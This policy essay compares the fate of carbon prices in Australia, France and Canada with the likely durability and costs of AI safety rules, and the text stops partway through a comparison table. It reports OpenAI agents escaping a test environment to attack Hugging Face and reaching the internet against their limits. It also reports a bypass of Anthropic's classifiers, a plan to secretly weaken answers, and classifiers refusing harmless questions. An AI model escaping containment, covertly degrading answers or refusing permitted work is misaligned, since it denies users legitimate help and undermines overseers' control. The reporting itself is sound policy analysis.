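# How durable are AI safety rules once voters can see what they cost?

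## What does it mean for a costly safety rule to last?

Many rules that guard against harm make people pay now for protection later. Carbon pricing, a charge on greenhouse gas emissions, has the best-documented political history of these rules. Laws that require companies to test AI systems or report accidents involving them are much newer. In both cases, the question is whether the rule survives once voters and firms notice its cost.

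In 2019 a Liberal government in Canada began charging for the carbon in petrol, heating gas and other fuels, and it returned most of the money to households. *Bill C-4*, a summary for Canadian legislators (Brosseau, Good and colleagues, 2025), reports the Parliamentary Budget Officer's estimate that the average household in each province under the charge would get back more than it paid, and that poorer households would gain most. Even so, another Liberal government set the charge to zero in March 2025. This was the first official act of the new prime minister, Mark Carney, who had called the policy "too divisive", according to CTV News' *Government moves to purge consumer carbon pricing from law*.

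A rule is durable if it stays in force and keeps changing behaviour after opponents try to remove or weaken it. Legislators can abolish a rule (repeal), keep it from getting stricter (freeze), postpone it (delay), or keep its name while removing some of its content (dilution). A rule can also lose its effect without a vote if it stays in law but the agency in charge stops inspecting or fining anyone (non-enforcement). State and provincial rules can also be blocked by a national law or order that stops the lower government from making or enforcing its own rules (preemption).

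The categories overlap. Carney's government set the charge to zero by regulation, but the charge stayed in statute until 12 March 2026, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Legislation to make life more affordable receives Royal Assent* (2026). For nearly a year the government kept the legal power to levy the charge, and the opposition Conservatives campaigned on the suspicion that the Liberals would use that power again. Anyone counting statutes would have counted the policy as still in place during that time.

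Whether a rule is still law is therefore a poor test of whether it has lasted. Jordan and Moore (2020), in *The Quest for Durability*, count a policy as durable only if it lasts for an unusually long time and keeps its influence throughout. They look separately at a policy's means (the tax or regulation itself), its goals and its outcomes, because the means can survive while the outcomes fade. Political scientists call this drift. For example, if a parliament never raises a welfare payment, inflation reduces its value even though nobody voted for a cut. An AI testing law could drift in the same way if it covered a fixed list of hazards and new models had abilities that the list omitted.

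Jordan and Moore also suggest that some policies may last because they are too ineffective for anyone to bother opposing. This can mislead anyone who studies long-lived rules, since many of them may be weak. Scholars also have no agreed minimum lifespan for a durable policy, though they often settle for one electoral cycle. Canada's charge would have passed that test, since it survived the elections of 2019 and 2021.

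### Carbon prices and their design

The Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition's *What is Carbon Pricing?* describes two main forms of carbon price. A carbon tax fixes the price of each tonne emitted, and total emissions depend on how people respond. Under emissions trading, or cap and trade, the government caps total emissions from certain sectors, issues permits up to that cap, and lets companies trade them, so the market sets the price.

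The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, seven more than a year earlier. They cover just over 29% of the world's emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Coverage is a poor measure of strength, however. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Carbon Pricing Falls Short*, the energy researcher Jesse Jenkins notes that in 2018 less than 1% of global emissions were priced at or above even a low estimate of the damage they cause.

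Revenue recycling is one of three design features that often come up in arguments over how to keep a carbon price in place. It means using the money the price raises for rebates, tax cuts or public spending. A rebate returns the money to households, usually as an equal sum per person or household. Canada's last rebate, in April 2025, gave a family of four in Alberta $456, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

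Salience is how noticeable a cost or benefit is to the people who bear or receive it. Canada's consumer carbon charge was 17.6 cents per litre of petrol just before it ended, as Krugel (2025) reported in *From the gas tank to the furnace, consumer carbon charge disappears*, and drivers paid it every time they filled up. Small costs can be more salient than large ones. According to DeLong (1982) in *Models of Regulation*, the American workplace safety agency OSHA got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for a booklet warning farmers about slipping on manure, than for any of its more important actions.

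A phase-in introduces a rule in scheduled steps, by date, by stringency or by who is covered. Canada's carbon charge began at $20 a tonne in 2019 and was due to reach $170 in 2030, according to ESG Today's *Carney Eliminates Canada's Consumer Carbon Tax*. Some rules also have a safety valve, a built-in limit or adjustment that loosens the rule when its cost passes a set level. For example, an emissions market might release extra permits above a certain price. The legislature agreed to this loosening in advance and the rule can tighten again when costs fall, so it differs from dilution, though the effect can look similar.

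### Who pays, who gains, and when

All of these devices address the same difficulty. Finnegan's *Changing prices in a changing climate* (2018) treats a fuel tax rise as a kind of investment in which voters pay in the short term for public goods that arrive at some point in the future. The published version adds that the main benefit, a stable climate, takes decades to produce and is spread across the whole world. That benefit also consists of something not happening.

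Voters see the cost of a preventive rule on every bill, but years without a disaster give them little evidence that it works. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of some disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then about 90% with the rule and 82% without it, so a quiet decade is likely either way. If a voter starts out thinking it equally likely that the rule works as promised or does nothing, ten quiet years should raise the voter's estimate that it works from 50% to only about 53%. A disaster during the decade should lower it to about 34%. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for rare events in general. A quiet period is weak evidence that a rule works, while a disaster is fairly strong evidence that it doesn't.

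Politicians seem to act as if voters will punish them for such costs. Finnegan compared petrol taxes in twenty rich democracies between 1978 and 2013 and found lower rates where the governing party faced a closer race for re-election. The link was strongest where people used a lot of petrol and almost absent where they used little. These are correlations, though the analysis controls for fixed differences between countries and for shocks that affected all of them in a given year.

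Carbon pricing is unusually hard to keep in place, even compared with other climate policies. Karapin (2020), in *The Political Viability of Carbon Pricing*, points out that building codes often pay for themselves after a foreseeable period, and that fuel efficiency standards put uncertain costs on businesses, some of which stand to gain from the new technology. By contrast, a carbon price that reaches households is large, clear and permanent. Lessons from carbon pricing may be too pessimistic for rules whose costs companies absorb.

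The standard way of sorting such differences comes from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who asked whether a policy's costs and benefits are each spread widely or concentrated on a few. He matched each of the four combinations to its own kind of politics. The names below follow DeLong's summary, and the examples draw on Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980).

| | Benefits widely spread | Benefits concentrated |
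|---|---|---|
| **Costs widely spread** | Majoritarian politics: social security paid for by general taxes | Client politics: a subsidy for one product |
| **Costs concentrated** | Entrepreneurial politics: car safety laws passed over industry's objections | Interest-group politics: labour and management fighting over unfair labour practices |

A fuel tax fits best in the majoritarian cell because nearly everyone pays something and gains something from a more stable climate. The fit is imperfect, since oil refiners and coal-burning utilities lose far more than the average driver. A carbon price on factories alone would belong with the car safety laws.

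Fuel taxes have caused many political fights, although Gustavsson reasoned that, ideology aside, there is little cause for one in that cell, where costs and benefits are both widely spread. The most likely reason is that Wilson's table shows who bears the costs and who gets the benefits, but not when they do so or whether they notice. If everyone sees the cost every week and nobody sees the benefit, the cost can outweigh the benefit even though both are widely spread.

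Wilson also expected arguments over whether government should act at all to die down once a policy was in place, but in Canada they did not. Gustavsson challenges Wilson on the choice of baseline, and each side in a repeal fight can pick the one that suits it. Compared with having no carbon charge, a rebate only returns money the state has just taken, but compared with last year, when people were already getting the cheque, repeal takes something away.

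AI safety requirements, meaning legal duties to reduce serious harm from AI, mostly begin in the entrepreneurial cell of Wilson's table. Many bind only frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but protect everyone. If those companies pass the cost on through higher prices or slower products, the politics could come to resemble those of a fuel tax, whose cost is spread across the public. DeLong relays the objection that Wilson's table has no place for the common situation in which nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, and this objection applies strongly to AI safety requirements.

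### New policies, new politics

A law's costs and benefits can change after it passes, because the law itself changes who cares about it. In 1935 the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote of tariffs, in a line scholars still quote: "New policies create a new politics." Tariffs supported industries that depended on them, and those industries then fought to keep them. Those the tariffs hurt adapted, ran out of means to keep fighting, or went out of business.

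Policy feedback is the modern name for this process, in which a rule in force creates supporters or opponents who then affect its survival. Jordan and Moore count a policy's effects as feedback only if they later entrench, amend or destroy the policy itself. When a company installs new filters to comply with a rule, that is an effect of the rule. It becomes feedback if the company then lobbies to keep the rule so that rivals must buy filters too.

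Policy feedback works in two ways, a distinction Jordan and Moore take from the political scientist Paul Pierson. First, a policy can give people money, or a reason to make investments they would lose if it ended. Pensions did this for American retirees, who became their strongest defenders. Second, a policy affects what people notice and whom they hold responsible. A rebate should win support because it gives households money, but it may not if they notice the charge and overlook the payment.

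Elite cues, the signals that tell supporters of a party or leader what to think of a policy, are also part of the interpretive route. Negative feedback becomes backlash when voters, firms or politicians quickly organise to reverse the rule. Jordan and Moore expect hostile feedback to be especially likely when a rule concentrates costs on a small group and spreads benefits widely, because those who bear the costs know they are affected, while most of those who benefit do not.

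### The range of AI safety requirements

How much opposition an AI rule attracts will depend partly on how much it requires. The lightest kind requires a developer to publish a safety policy explaining how it looks for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Such a law can leave the policy's content almost entirely to the company. Incident reporting requires more, because the developer must notify a public authority, normally by a deadline, when something has gone seriously wrong. This gives outsiders information that the developer might have preferred to keep private.

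Testing and audit come next. A testing duty requires the developer to check a system for particular hazards, and an audit requires someone else to examine the tests or the company's conduct. The high-risk obligations in the European Union's AI Act are roughly at this level. They cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and medical devices, so they apply to many firms that have never trained a frontier model.

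Requiring permission before release is a larger step, because the product stays off the market until a regulator agrees. Medicines already work this way, and they don't fit neatly into the pattern of visible costs and invisible benefits. DeLong observes that an official at the American drug regulator sees approving a harmful drug as a catastrophe, while the patients who might have lived had a good drug arrived sooner do not register in the same way. Some of the largest costs of a licensing rule may therefore be the hardest to see. A regulator of AI models could face the same imbalance, because a harmful release would make the front page, while mainly the maker would notice if a useful model were held back for a year.

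Limits on training restrict developers the most. They might forbid a developer to train any model above a set amount of computing power, or to train certain models until it has met stated safety conditions. The order from publication to training limits reflects how much freedom each rule takes from the developer. This is only loosely related to expense, since a thorough audit could cost more than a quick licence, but it makes it easier to recognise when a rule has been diluted. For example, a legislature that replaces a licence with a duty to publish a safety policy still has an AI safety law, but developers no longer need permission to release a model.

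## What do AI safety rules cost, and who would notice?

A duty to publish a safety policy or file reports mainly takes up a developer's staff time. The most useful official estimate comes from a rule the US Department of Commerce proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the hours among 15 companies and gets 333 each, about two months of one employee's time.

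Three industry groups told the department that the official figure was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments firm and not an AI laboratory, gives a far higher figure of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart also asked three language models to act as a compliance officer under the Commerce rule, and their estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He takes this and similar exercises as a sign that officials guess low, but one of the three estimates was below the official figure, and none is based on records of actual work.

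State laws on frontier models also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Meeting the shorter deadline means keeping somebody on call, which is a small expense for the companies concerned. Brookings counts only about five to eight companies under the California law. Taxpayers bear some of the cost too. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature lists an "unknown but potentially significant" amount for enforcing the law's whistleblower protections.

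Rules on businesses that merely use AI cost each firm less but apply to many more firms. Economists working for California estimated that a business would spend 120 hours, or $6,768, on its first risk assessment under the state's new privacy regulations. Letting customers opt out of automated decisions would cost it another $21,874 to $32,810 in programming. As many as 52,326 businesses could face these duties, and the economists put the first-year total for both at about $1 billion. Rinehart (2025) later used four language models to estimate the cost of a broader California bill on automated decisions, AB 1018, and got $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years.

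*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) relays two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act: up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a study that Laurer and colleagues published in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. That percentage is not a sound basis for estimating the cost for a frontier model. On a $300 million training run it would come to $51 million, about a hundred times the €400,000 figure. Much of the compliance work is the same for small and large projects, so it takes up a larger share of a small project's budget.

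Who pays for a safety rule can also depend on which company in the supply chain it applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for one use. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises in proportion to the product's safety, while each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

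Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 4, and adding *x* units costs either company *x*². With no rule, each company adds one unit, the product reaches a safety level of 2, and each earns 3. Now a regulator requires the specialist alone to bring the product to 1.8. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product's safety level drops from 2 to 1.8. These numbers are invented, and the full model has the companies bargain over the split, but the effect still appears in a wide range of settings. Well-chosen standards for both companies can leave both better off. A weak rule aimed only at the specialists would put the cost on them, and they outnumber the developers and would have good reason to complain.

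Testing and monitoring cost more than reporting because they use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check every token (a word or piece of a word) that certain models produce in training and testing. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for signs such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run the models) that it monitors. Outside auditors would be an extra expense. OpenAI set up this system voluntarily but has since asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation by law.

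### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $300 million on training a model, releases one major model a year and has a billion users, roughly as many as the largest chatbots. The training cost is in line with *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which puts training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars and reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

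The calculation uses Wan's upper figure of $815,500 for paperwork. Its low alternative is the official estimate of 333 hours at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in California's assessment. The monitoring estimate applies OpenAI's 20% figure to spending on inference that the developer must monitor, which is assumed to be a third of the training budget.

A three-month delay causes two losses. The developer has less time to sell the model. If rivals make it obsolete a year after it was ready, whatever its release date, a quarter of the training money is wasted. Users go three months without the new model, which the calculation assumes is worth $1 a month more to the average user than the old one.

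| Cost | Total | Share of the training run | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, official estimate | $33,500 | 0.01% | 0.003 cents |
| Reporting, Wan's upper figure | $815,500 | 0.3% | 0.08 cents |
| Monitoring | $20 million | 7% | 2 cents |
| Three-month delay, loss to the developer | $75 million | 25% | 7.5 cents |
| Three-month delay, loss to users | $3 billion | 1,000% | $3 |

Reporting costs very little on any reasonable assumption. If Wan's figure were a hundred times too low, the cost would still be only about 8 cents per user, though the developer would certainly notice the total of $82 million. Reporting is also a small share of the training cost, whichever estimate of that cost is used. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold, costs around $100 million, which would raise the share to 0.8%.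 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a 2024 report of a trend towards training runs of about $10 billion, which would lower it to less than 0.01%.

The delay costs far more, but that estimate is much less certain. The $1 a month is a guess, though even at 10 cents the loss to users would equal the whole cost of training. The calculation also assumes that the developer would otherwise have released the model at once. If the required tests run alongside training, or if the company would have spent those three months testing anyway, the rule adds little delay. The table leaves out the customers a developer would lose if it had to wait while its rivals did not, as well as any harm that the extra testing prevents.

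The public would probably bear most of the cost of delaying an AI model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that competition may pass most of AI's economic value to end users rather than developers. Nobody is billed when a model comes out in June instead of March, so users would hardly notice the loss, just as patients hardly notice when a regulator approves a drug late.

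A limit on training is like a delay with no end date. On the same assumptions, it costs each user $12 for every year they spend one model behind. If better models also speed up research and raise productivity, the limit slows economic growth too, and the $12 figure omits most of that loss. Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth differ too widely to support a single estimate of the total cost.

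### Safety costs that people have already met

In 2026 the public first experienced AI safety measures that got in the way. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and warned that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. The day after the launch, the harmless question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

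The burden was very uneven across the outside tests collected in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis recorded the switch on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long, multi-step tasks, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35%, and Vals AI got refusals on nearly every question in biology and cybersecurity. Most people could use Fable 5 without noticing the safeguards, while a biologist got little of the improvement over the older model. Anthropic also charges customers for some refused requests, including those its biology classifier stops, even when the model has produced no output.

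The angriest reaction was to Anthropic's plan to weaken Fable 5's answers, without telling the user, whenever a request seemed to be about developing frontier language models. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called this "shockingly hostile". By the following evening Anthropic had dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users would now see when the weaker model took over.

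Anthropic chose these safeguards, but the US government caused the longest interruption. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The company trained a new classifier to block the method, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

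OpenAI's pauses were much harder for the public to notice. In the summer, its agents, models that use software tools on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. On 20 September, another agent, which was meant to have no internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company then paused training of its most advanced models again. OpenAI said this pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further for weaknesses. The pause affected models still in development, so customers kept the products they had. In August, OpenAI had written of "great cost and delays" from its tighter security, but it gave no sum.

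A company that slows down alone also risks falling behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public. A law that bound both companies would remove much of that risk, though users would still have to wait for new releases.

The wait could become indefinite. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The public would then lose the benefit of using those models directly, while the companies could still use them for research. Some sources want the companies to stop training new models altogether. An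 Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may hold back "even when it costs us".

Apart from the export controls, all of these were company decisions, so they do not measure the cost of any AI safety law. Such a law might also face more political trouble than these decisions suggest. Users who disliked Fable 5's refusals blamed Anthropic, which could loosen its classifiers within days. If a law had required the same classifiers, Anthropic could have told its customers to complain to the legislature.

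### How far does the comparison with carbon pricing go?

The table compares a carbon price on household fuels with safety requirements for frontier developers. Rules for the many businesses that use AI would differ in several rows, especially the number of firms.

| | Carbon price on fuels | AI safety requirements for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Households and businesses, through fuel prices | Developers at first, then users through delays, refusals or higher prices |
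| **How often the payer is reminded** | At every fill-up and on every heating bill | Developers constantly; users when the system refuses a request or a release is late |
| **Is money raised?** | Yes, often enough to pay rebates | Almost none, apart from fines |
| **When benefits arrive** | Over decades | Possibly within a few years, mostly as accidents that do not happen |
| **Firms regulated** | Fuel suppliers, with the cost passed on to nearly everyone | About five to eight under California's law |
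| **Exposure to foreign rivals** | High for heavy industry, low for drivers | High, since customers can use a foreign model online |

The lighter AI rules start with an advantage over a carbon price because they cost less and the cost is less visible. But they raise no revenue, so a government that wants to compensate people for slower or more restricted AI would have to find the money elsewhere.

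An essay in Resources, a magazine on environmental and energy policy, argues that lessons from climate policy apply to AI. It borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong action now if the likelihood is highly uncertain. Communities often support coal, oil and gas production because it brings jobs and public revenue, so the essay says AI companies should offer similar benefits to the places that host their data centres. It also suggests that a "token tax" on AI could pay into a permanent public fund, like those in which Alaska and Norway invest oil money. Finally, it warns that mass job losses would lead voters to reward candidates who run against AI.

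Most of this advice is about AI's effects on jobs, profits and land, and safety requirements account for a small part of those effects. Requiring developers to test their models does not close workplaces the way climate policy can close coal mines. The token tax is the exception, because it would work much like a carbon price. It would raise money that a government could return to the public, but it would also raise the price of every request if developers passed it on.

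Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written in ChatGPT's first months, recommends learning from the climate movement, but some of the differences it lists weaken the analogy and should make AI rules easier to keep. Cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the world's machinery at a cost of many trillions of dollars, while the essay predicts that the dollar cost of AI safety will be "trivial in comparison". Many people who build AI also accept that it is dangerous, whereas few in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the climate problem for much of the movement's history.

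Other differences make AI rules harder to defend. Scientists can measure global warming, but they have no agreed measure of AI risk. Climate campaigners can point to new wind farms and jobs, while progress in AI safety may mean a better understanding of how a neural network behaves, or another year without a disaster. Clean energy became cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels, which won over people with no interest in the climate. Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever have the same commercial advantage over unsafe AI.

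"Trivial" has proved an accurate description of paperwork, but it is less accurate for a 20% monitoring overhead and wrong for a long delay. The carbon comparison is therefore a poor guide to rules that mainly require reports, and a better one to rules that hold back models or block requests. Even for those rules the comparison is imperfect, because a driver knows the carbon charge per litre, while an AI user can only guess what a better model would have been worth.

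Foreign competition is the part of the comparison most likely to change. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how many climate campaigners long saw China as an obstacle, with good reason, because it refused binding targets for years. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. According to the essay, opponents of AI safety rules often make a similar argument, that China would race ahead. That assumption could also prove wrong. But China could sell its solar panels abroad, and it is less clear what it would earn from testing its AI models more carefully.

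## Why did Australia, France and Canada repeal or freeze their carbon prices?

Australia's carbon price lasted two years, and Canada's consumer charge lasted six. France has kept its carbon tax at the 2018 rate. The three governments designed their policies quite differently. Australia charged large emitters and cut income tax, France raised fuel duty without a general rebate, and Canada charged fuel users and paid most of the money back.

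### Australia

During the 2010 election campaign the Australian prime minister, Julia Gillard, said, "There will be no carbon tax under the Government I lead." The election left her Labor Party short of a majority. To stay in office she agreed with the Greens and three independents to look at ways of pricing carbon, and parliament passed the resulting scheme in November 2011. The opposition called this a broken promise. Talberg, Swoboda and colleagues (2013) explained to members of parliament in *Bills Digest no. 16 2013–14* that whether Gillard broke her promise depends on whether the scheme was really a tax.

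Australia's scheme was a cap-and-trade market, but for the first three years, from July 2012, the government would sell permits at a fixed price. This would start at A$23 a tonne and rise slightly each year until July 2015, when the market would begin setting the price. A fixed price that firms have to pay the government looks much like a tax, and Gillard eventually stopped objecting to the word "tax". According to *A Referendum on the Carbon Tax?* (Rootes, 2014), she had said throughout the 2010 campaign that she meant to price carbon after more consultation, and she later admitted that it had been a mistake to give way on the label. In a poll by Essential Report, 59% of respondents, including a third of Labor voters, agreed that she had broken a promise and should wait for another election before acting.

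Most people had little direct contact with Australia's carbon price, which applied to about 350 large emitters and excluded household petrol. According to the Australian Government's *Helping households* (2012), the average household would pay A$9.90 a week more because of the carbon price, about half of it in electricity and gas bills, and receive A$10.10 a week in help. The help came as higher benefits and an income tax cut, which raised the amount people could earn tax-free from A$6,000 to A$18,200.

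Most Australian voters expected the carbon price to leave them worse off. In an Essential Report poll in July 2011, around the time the government published its plan, 69% said they would be worse off and 10% said they would be better off. The government had promised to cover the average cost for all low-income households, yet 56% of people earning less than A$600 a week expected to lose money. The day after the price took effect, an interviewer told Gillard that 51% of people in a new poll still thought they would be worse off, according to the *Transcript of interview with David Koch, Sunrise* (2012). She replied that people would be able to judge for themselves.

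Many Australians may never have connected the tax cut with the carbon price, because it showed up only as slightly higher pay, with no label. Logg-Scarvell (2025) writes in *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada* that the government's failure to link the help to the carbon revenue was probably a major factor in the scheme's collapse. It also made repeal easier, because people didn't have to defend the carbon price to keep the money. Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, offered to scrap the carbon price and let people keep the tax cuts, and his government's repeal package cancelled only a second round of income tax cuts due in 2015.

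Industry also got help worth A$9.2 billion over three years, according to the broadcaster SBS. The exporters with the highest emissions received free permits for up to 94.5% of their industry's average emissions, and coal power stations received cash. The Minerals Council of Australia still called the scheme "the world's biggest carbon tax". After Abbott won power, most business groups backed repeal, including some that had earlier accepted carbon pricing. Half of voters thought households were getting too little compensation, and a third thought industry was getting too much.

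Abbott attacked the carbon price plan as soon as Gillard agreed to it. He promised to "axe the tax" and claimed it would wipe the steel town of Whyalla off the map, while his ally Barnaby Joyce warned that a leg of lamb would cost A$100. In August 2011, ten months before anyone had to pay, thousands rallied outside parliament in Canberra to hear both men speak. Peta Credlin, Abbott's former chief of staff, later admitted that the policy was never a carbon tax and called the fight over it "brutal retail politics", according to SBS's *Carbon tax just brutal politics*.

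In June 2013 Labor replaced Gillard with Kevin Rudd, who promised to let the market set the price a year earlier than planned. By August the Treasury assumed a price of only about A$6 a tonne for 2014–15. Abbott answered that Rudd was just swapping a fixed tax for a floating one.

Abbott won the election on 7 September 2013 with a 30-seat majority. He had called it a referendum on the carbon tax, but Rootes saw it more as a vote against Labor. The vote for Abbott's coalition rose by only 1.8 percentage points, and people in one poll ranked climate change last of eleven issues that might affect their vote. The ranking only partly supports Rootes's view, because someone who didn't care about the climate might still have voted to get rid of the tax.

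Australia repealed its carbon price in July 2014, though some accounts date the repeal to 2013. Labor and the Greens controlled the Senate until that July. Senators rejected the repeal in March 2014 and again on 10 July, according to News Sniffer's *Carbon tax repealed*. They passed it a week later with the votes of a new party led by Clive Palmer, a coal magnate whose company reportedly owed more than A$6 million under the scheme. The Parliament of Australia's *Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Act 2014* (2014) received assent on 17 July and was backdated to 1 July.

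To pass the repeal of its carbon price, the Australian government had to keep the national renewable energy target and the agency that funds renewable projects, Mondaq reported. Officials also began preparing new limits on large emitters, called the Safeguard Mechanism, which a later Labor government strengthened.

### France

France built its carbon tax into its existing fuel duty. The tax began at €7 a tonne in 2014 and reached €44.60 by 2018. The 2018 budget scheduled increases to €65.40 in 2020 and €86.20 in 2022, according to Connaissance des Énergies.

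The early increases in France's carbon tax caused little trouble, probably because energy was getting cheaper. The French climate economics institute I4CE (2022) reports that between 2013 and 2016 the tax added €83 a year to the average household's energy bill, while falling market prices reduced it by €450. By 2018 oil prices were rising again, and the government had just scheduled steeper tax increases.

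In November 2018 drivers in yellow safety vests began blocking roads and roundabouts across France. The carbon tax was then between 12.5 and 14 cents a litre. The increase planned for January 2019 would have added only about 3 cents, although a separate rise in diesel duty was also coming. The Carbon Tax Center (2021) quotes the view that fuel tax was merely the "lightning rod" for the protests. On this view, the underlying cause was a tax package that people saw as unfair because it cut taxes for richer households while raising fuel prices.

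Exemptions added to the unfairness. That month, the Chaire Economie du Climat (2018), a research group, complained that farmers and railways were still exempt. CGDD (2020), a department of the French environment ministry, later found that carbon pricing still differed greatly between households and businesses because businesses had special tax arrangements.

In December 2018 the French government suspended the next carbon tax increase and dropped the rest of the scheduled increases from the budget. Terra Nova's *Climat et fiscalité* (2019) warned two months later that the suspension might become permanent, and it is still in place. Alternatives Economiques (2022) observed that nobody seemed to want to address the tax in the 2022 presidential campaign. The rate is still about €45 a tonne, roughly half of what the government had planned for 2022, and inflation reduces its real value every year.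 According to the World Bank's *France carbon tax*, the tax raised €6.9 billion in 2025.

President Emmanuel Macron responded to the protests by convening 150 citizens, chosen by lottery, to propose climate measures. Parliament passed a weaker version of their proposals in 2021, according to Avosetta, a network of environmental lawyers. Fuel prices are still a sensitive subject. The European Union originally planned to open a carbon market for heating and road fuels on 1 January 2027, four months before the next French presidential election. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025) thinks this timing is the main reason France was slow to take a position on the new market.

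### Canada

Canada's 2018 law created a national charge for provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. By 2024 the charge had reached C$80 a tonne, and it was planned to rise to C$170 by 2030. The government returned about 90% of the money to households. Heavy industry paid under a separate system, which most big companies came to accept. Public anger was almost entirely about the charge on household fuels.

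Conservative provincial governments fought Canada's federal carbon charge from the start. Ontario and Alberta scrapped their predecessors' climate policies, and provinces challenged the federal charge in court. Ontario also made petrol stations put stickers on pumps showing what the charge supposedly cost. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2021, and the Liberals, who had introduced it, stayed in power.

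Canada's carbon charge was in much greater danger after 2022, when inflation was high and the federal Conservatives chose Pierre Poilievre as leader. He linked the 2023 increase to the rising cost of living and launched his own campaign to "axe the tax". Katz-Rosene argues in *Who really killed Canada's carbon tax?* that misinformation helped this campaign, but that the Liberals and their allies also did a lot of the damage.

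In 2023 the Canadian government exempted heating oil from its carbon price. Critics accused it of favouring the Atlantic provinces, where heating oil is most common. The exemption also undercut the government's best argument, which ministers had made for years, that most households got back more than they paid. If that was true, it was hard to see why households that heated with oil needed relief.

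Canada's carbon rebate was easy to miss. Until 2021 people claimed it through their annual tax forms. The government then switched to quarterly payments but did not label them clearly, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate*. The group, which campaigned for the policy, also blames opponents' use of reports by the Parliamentary Budget Officer. The officer found that most households came out ahead when only the direct cost of the charge was counted, but that only the poorest 40% did once wider effects on the economy were included. The group considers the assumptions behind the second estimate unrealistic, but opponents could quote it as an official figure.

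In 2024 the carbon charge began to lose the support of its political allies. Four provincial premiers, from the Liberals and the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP), publicly asked for an end or an alternative to it. The federal NDP ended the agreement that had kept the Liberals in power, which Katz-Rosene considers the most significant loss of support from a former ally. Finance Minister Chrystia Freeland resigned at the end of the year, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau soon announced that he would resign too.

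Freeland and Mark Carney then ran for the party leadership, promising to end the charge. Aaron Cosbey, a Canadian environmental economist, suggested to Resources for the Future in March 2025 that Carney still believed in the policy but thought it had become too difficult politically. Carney won, and drivers stopped paying the charge on 1 April 2025, but the industrial carbon price stayed in place.

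### Comparing the explanations

The usual explanations for these reversals are the cost of living, distrust of government, party competition, poor communication and bad design. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the three countries' histories.

| | Australia | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of living** | Weak: the biggest protests came before the price began | Strong: the tax and oil prices rose together | Strong: the repeal campaign took off during high inflation |
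| **Distrust** | Strong: the "broken promise" | Strong: the rich got tax cuts while fuel tax rose | Moderate: many people overlooked the rebate or doubted it |
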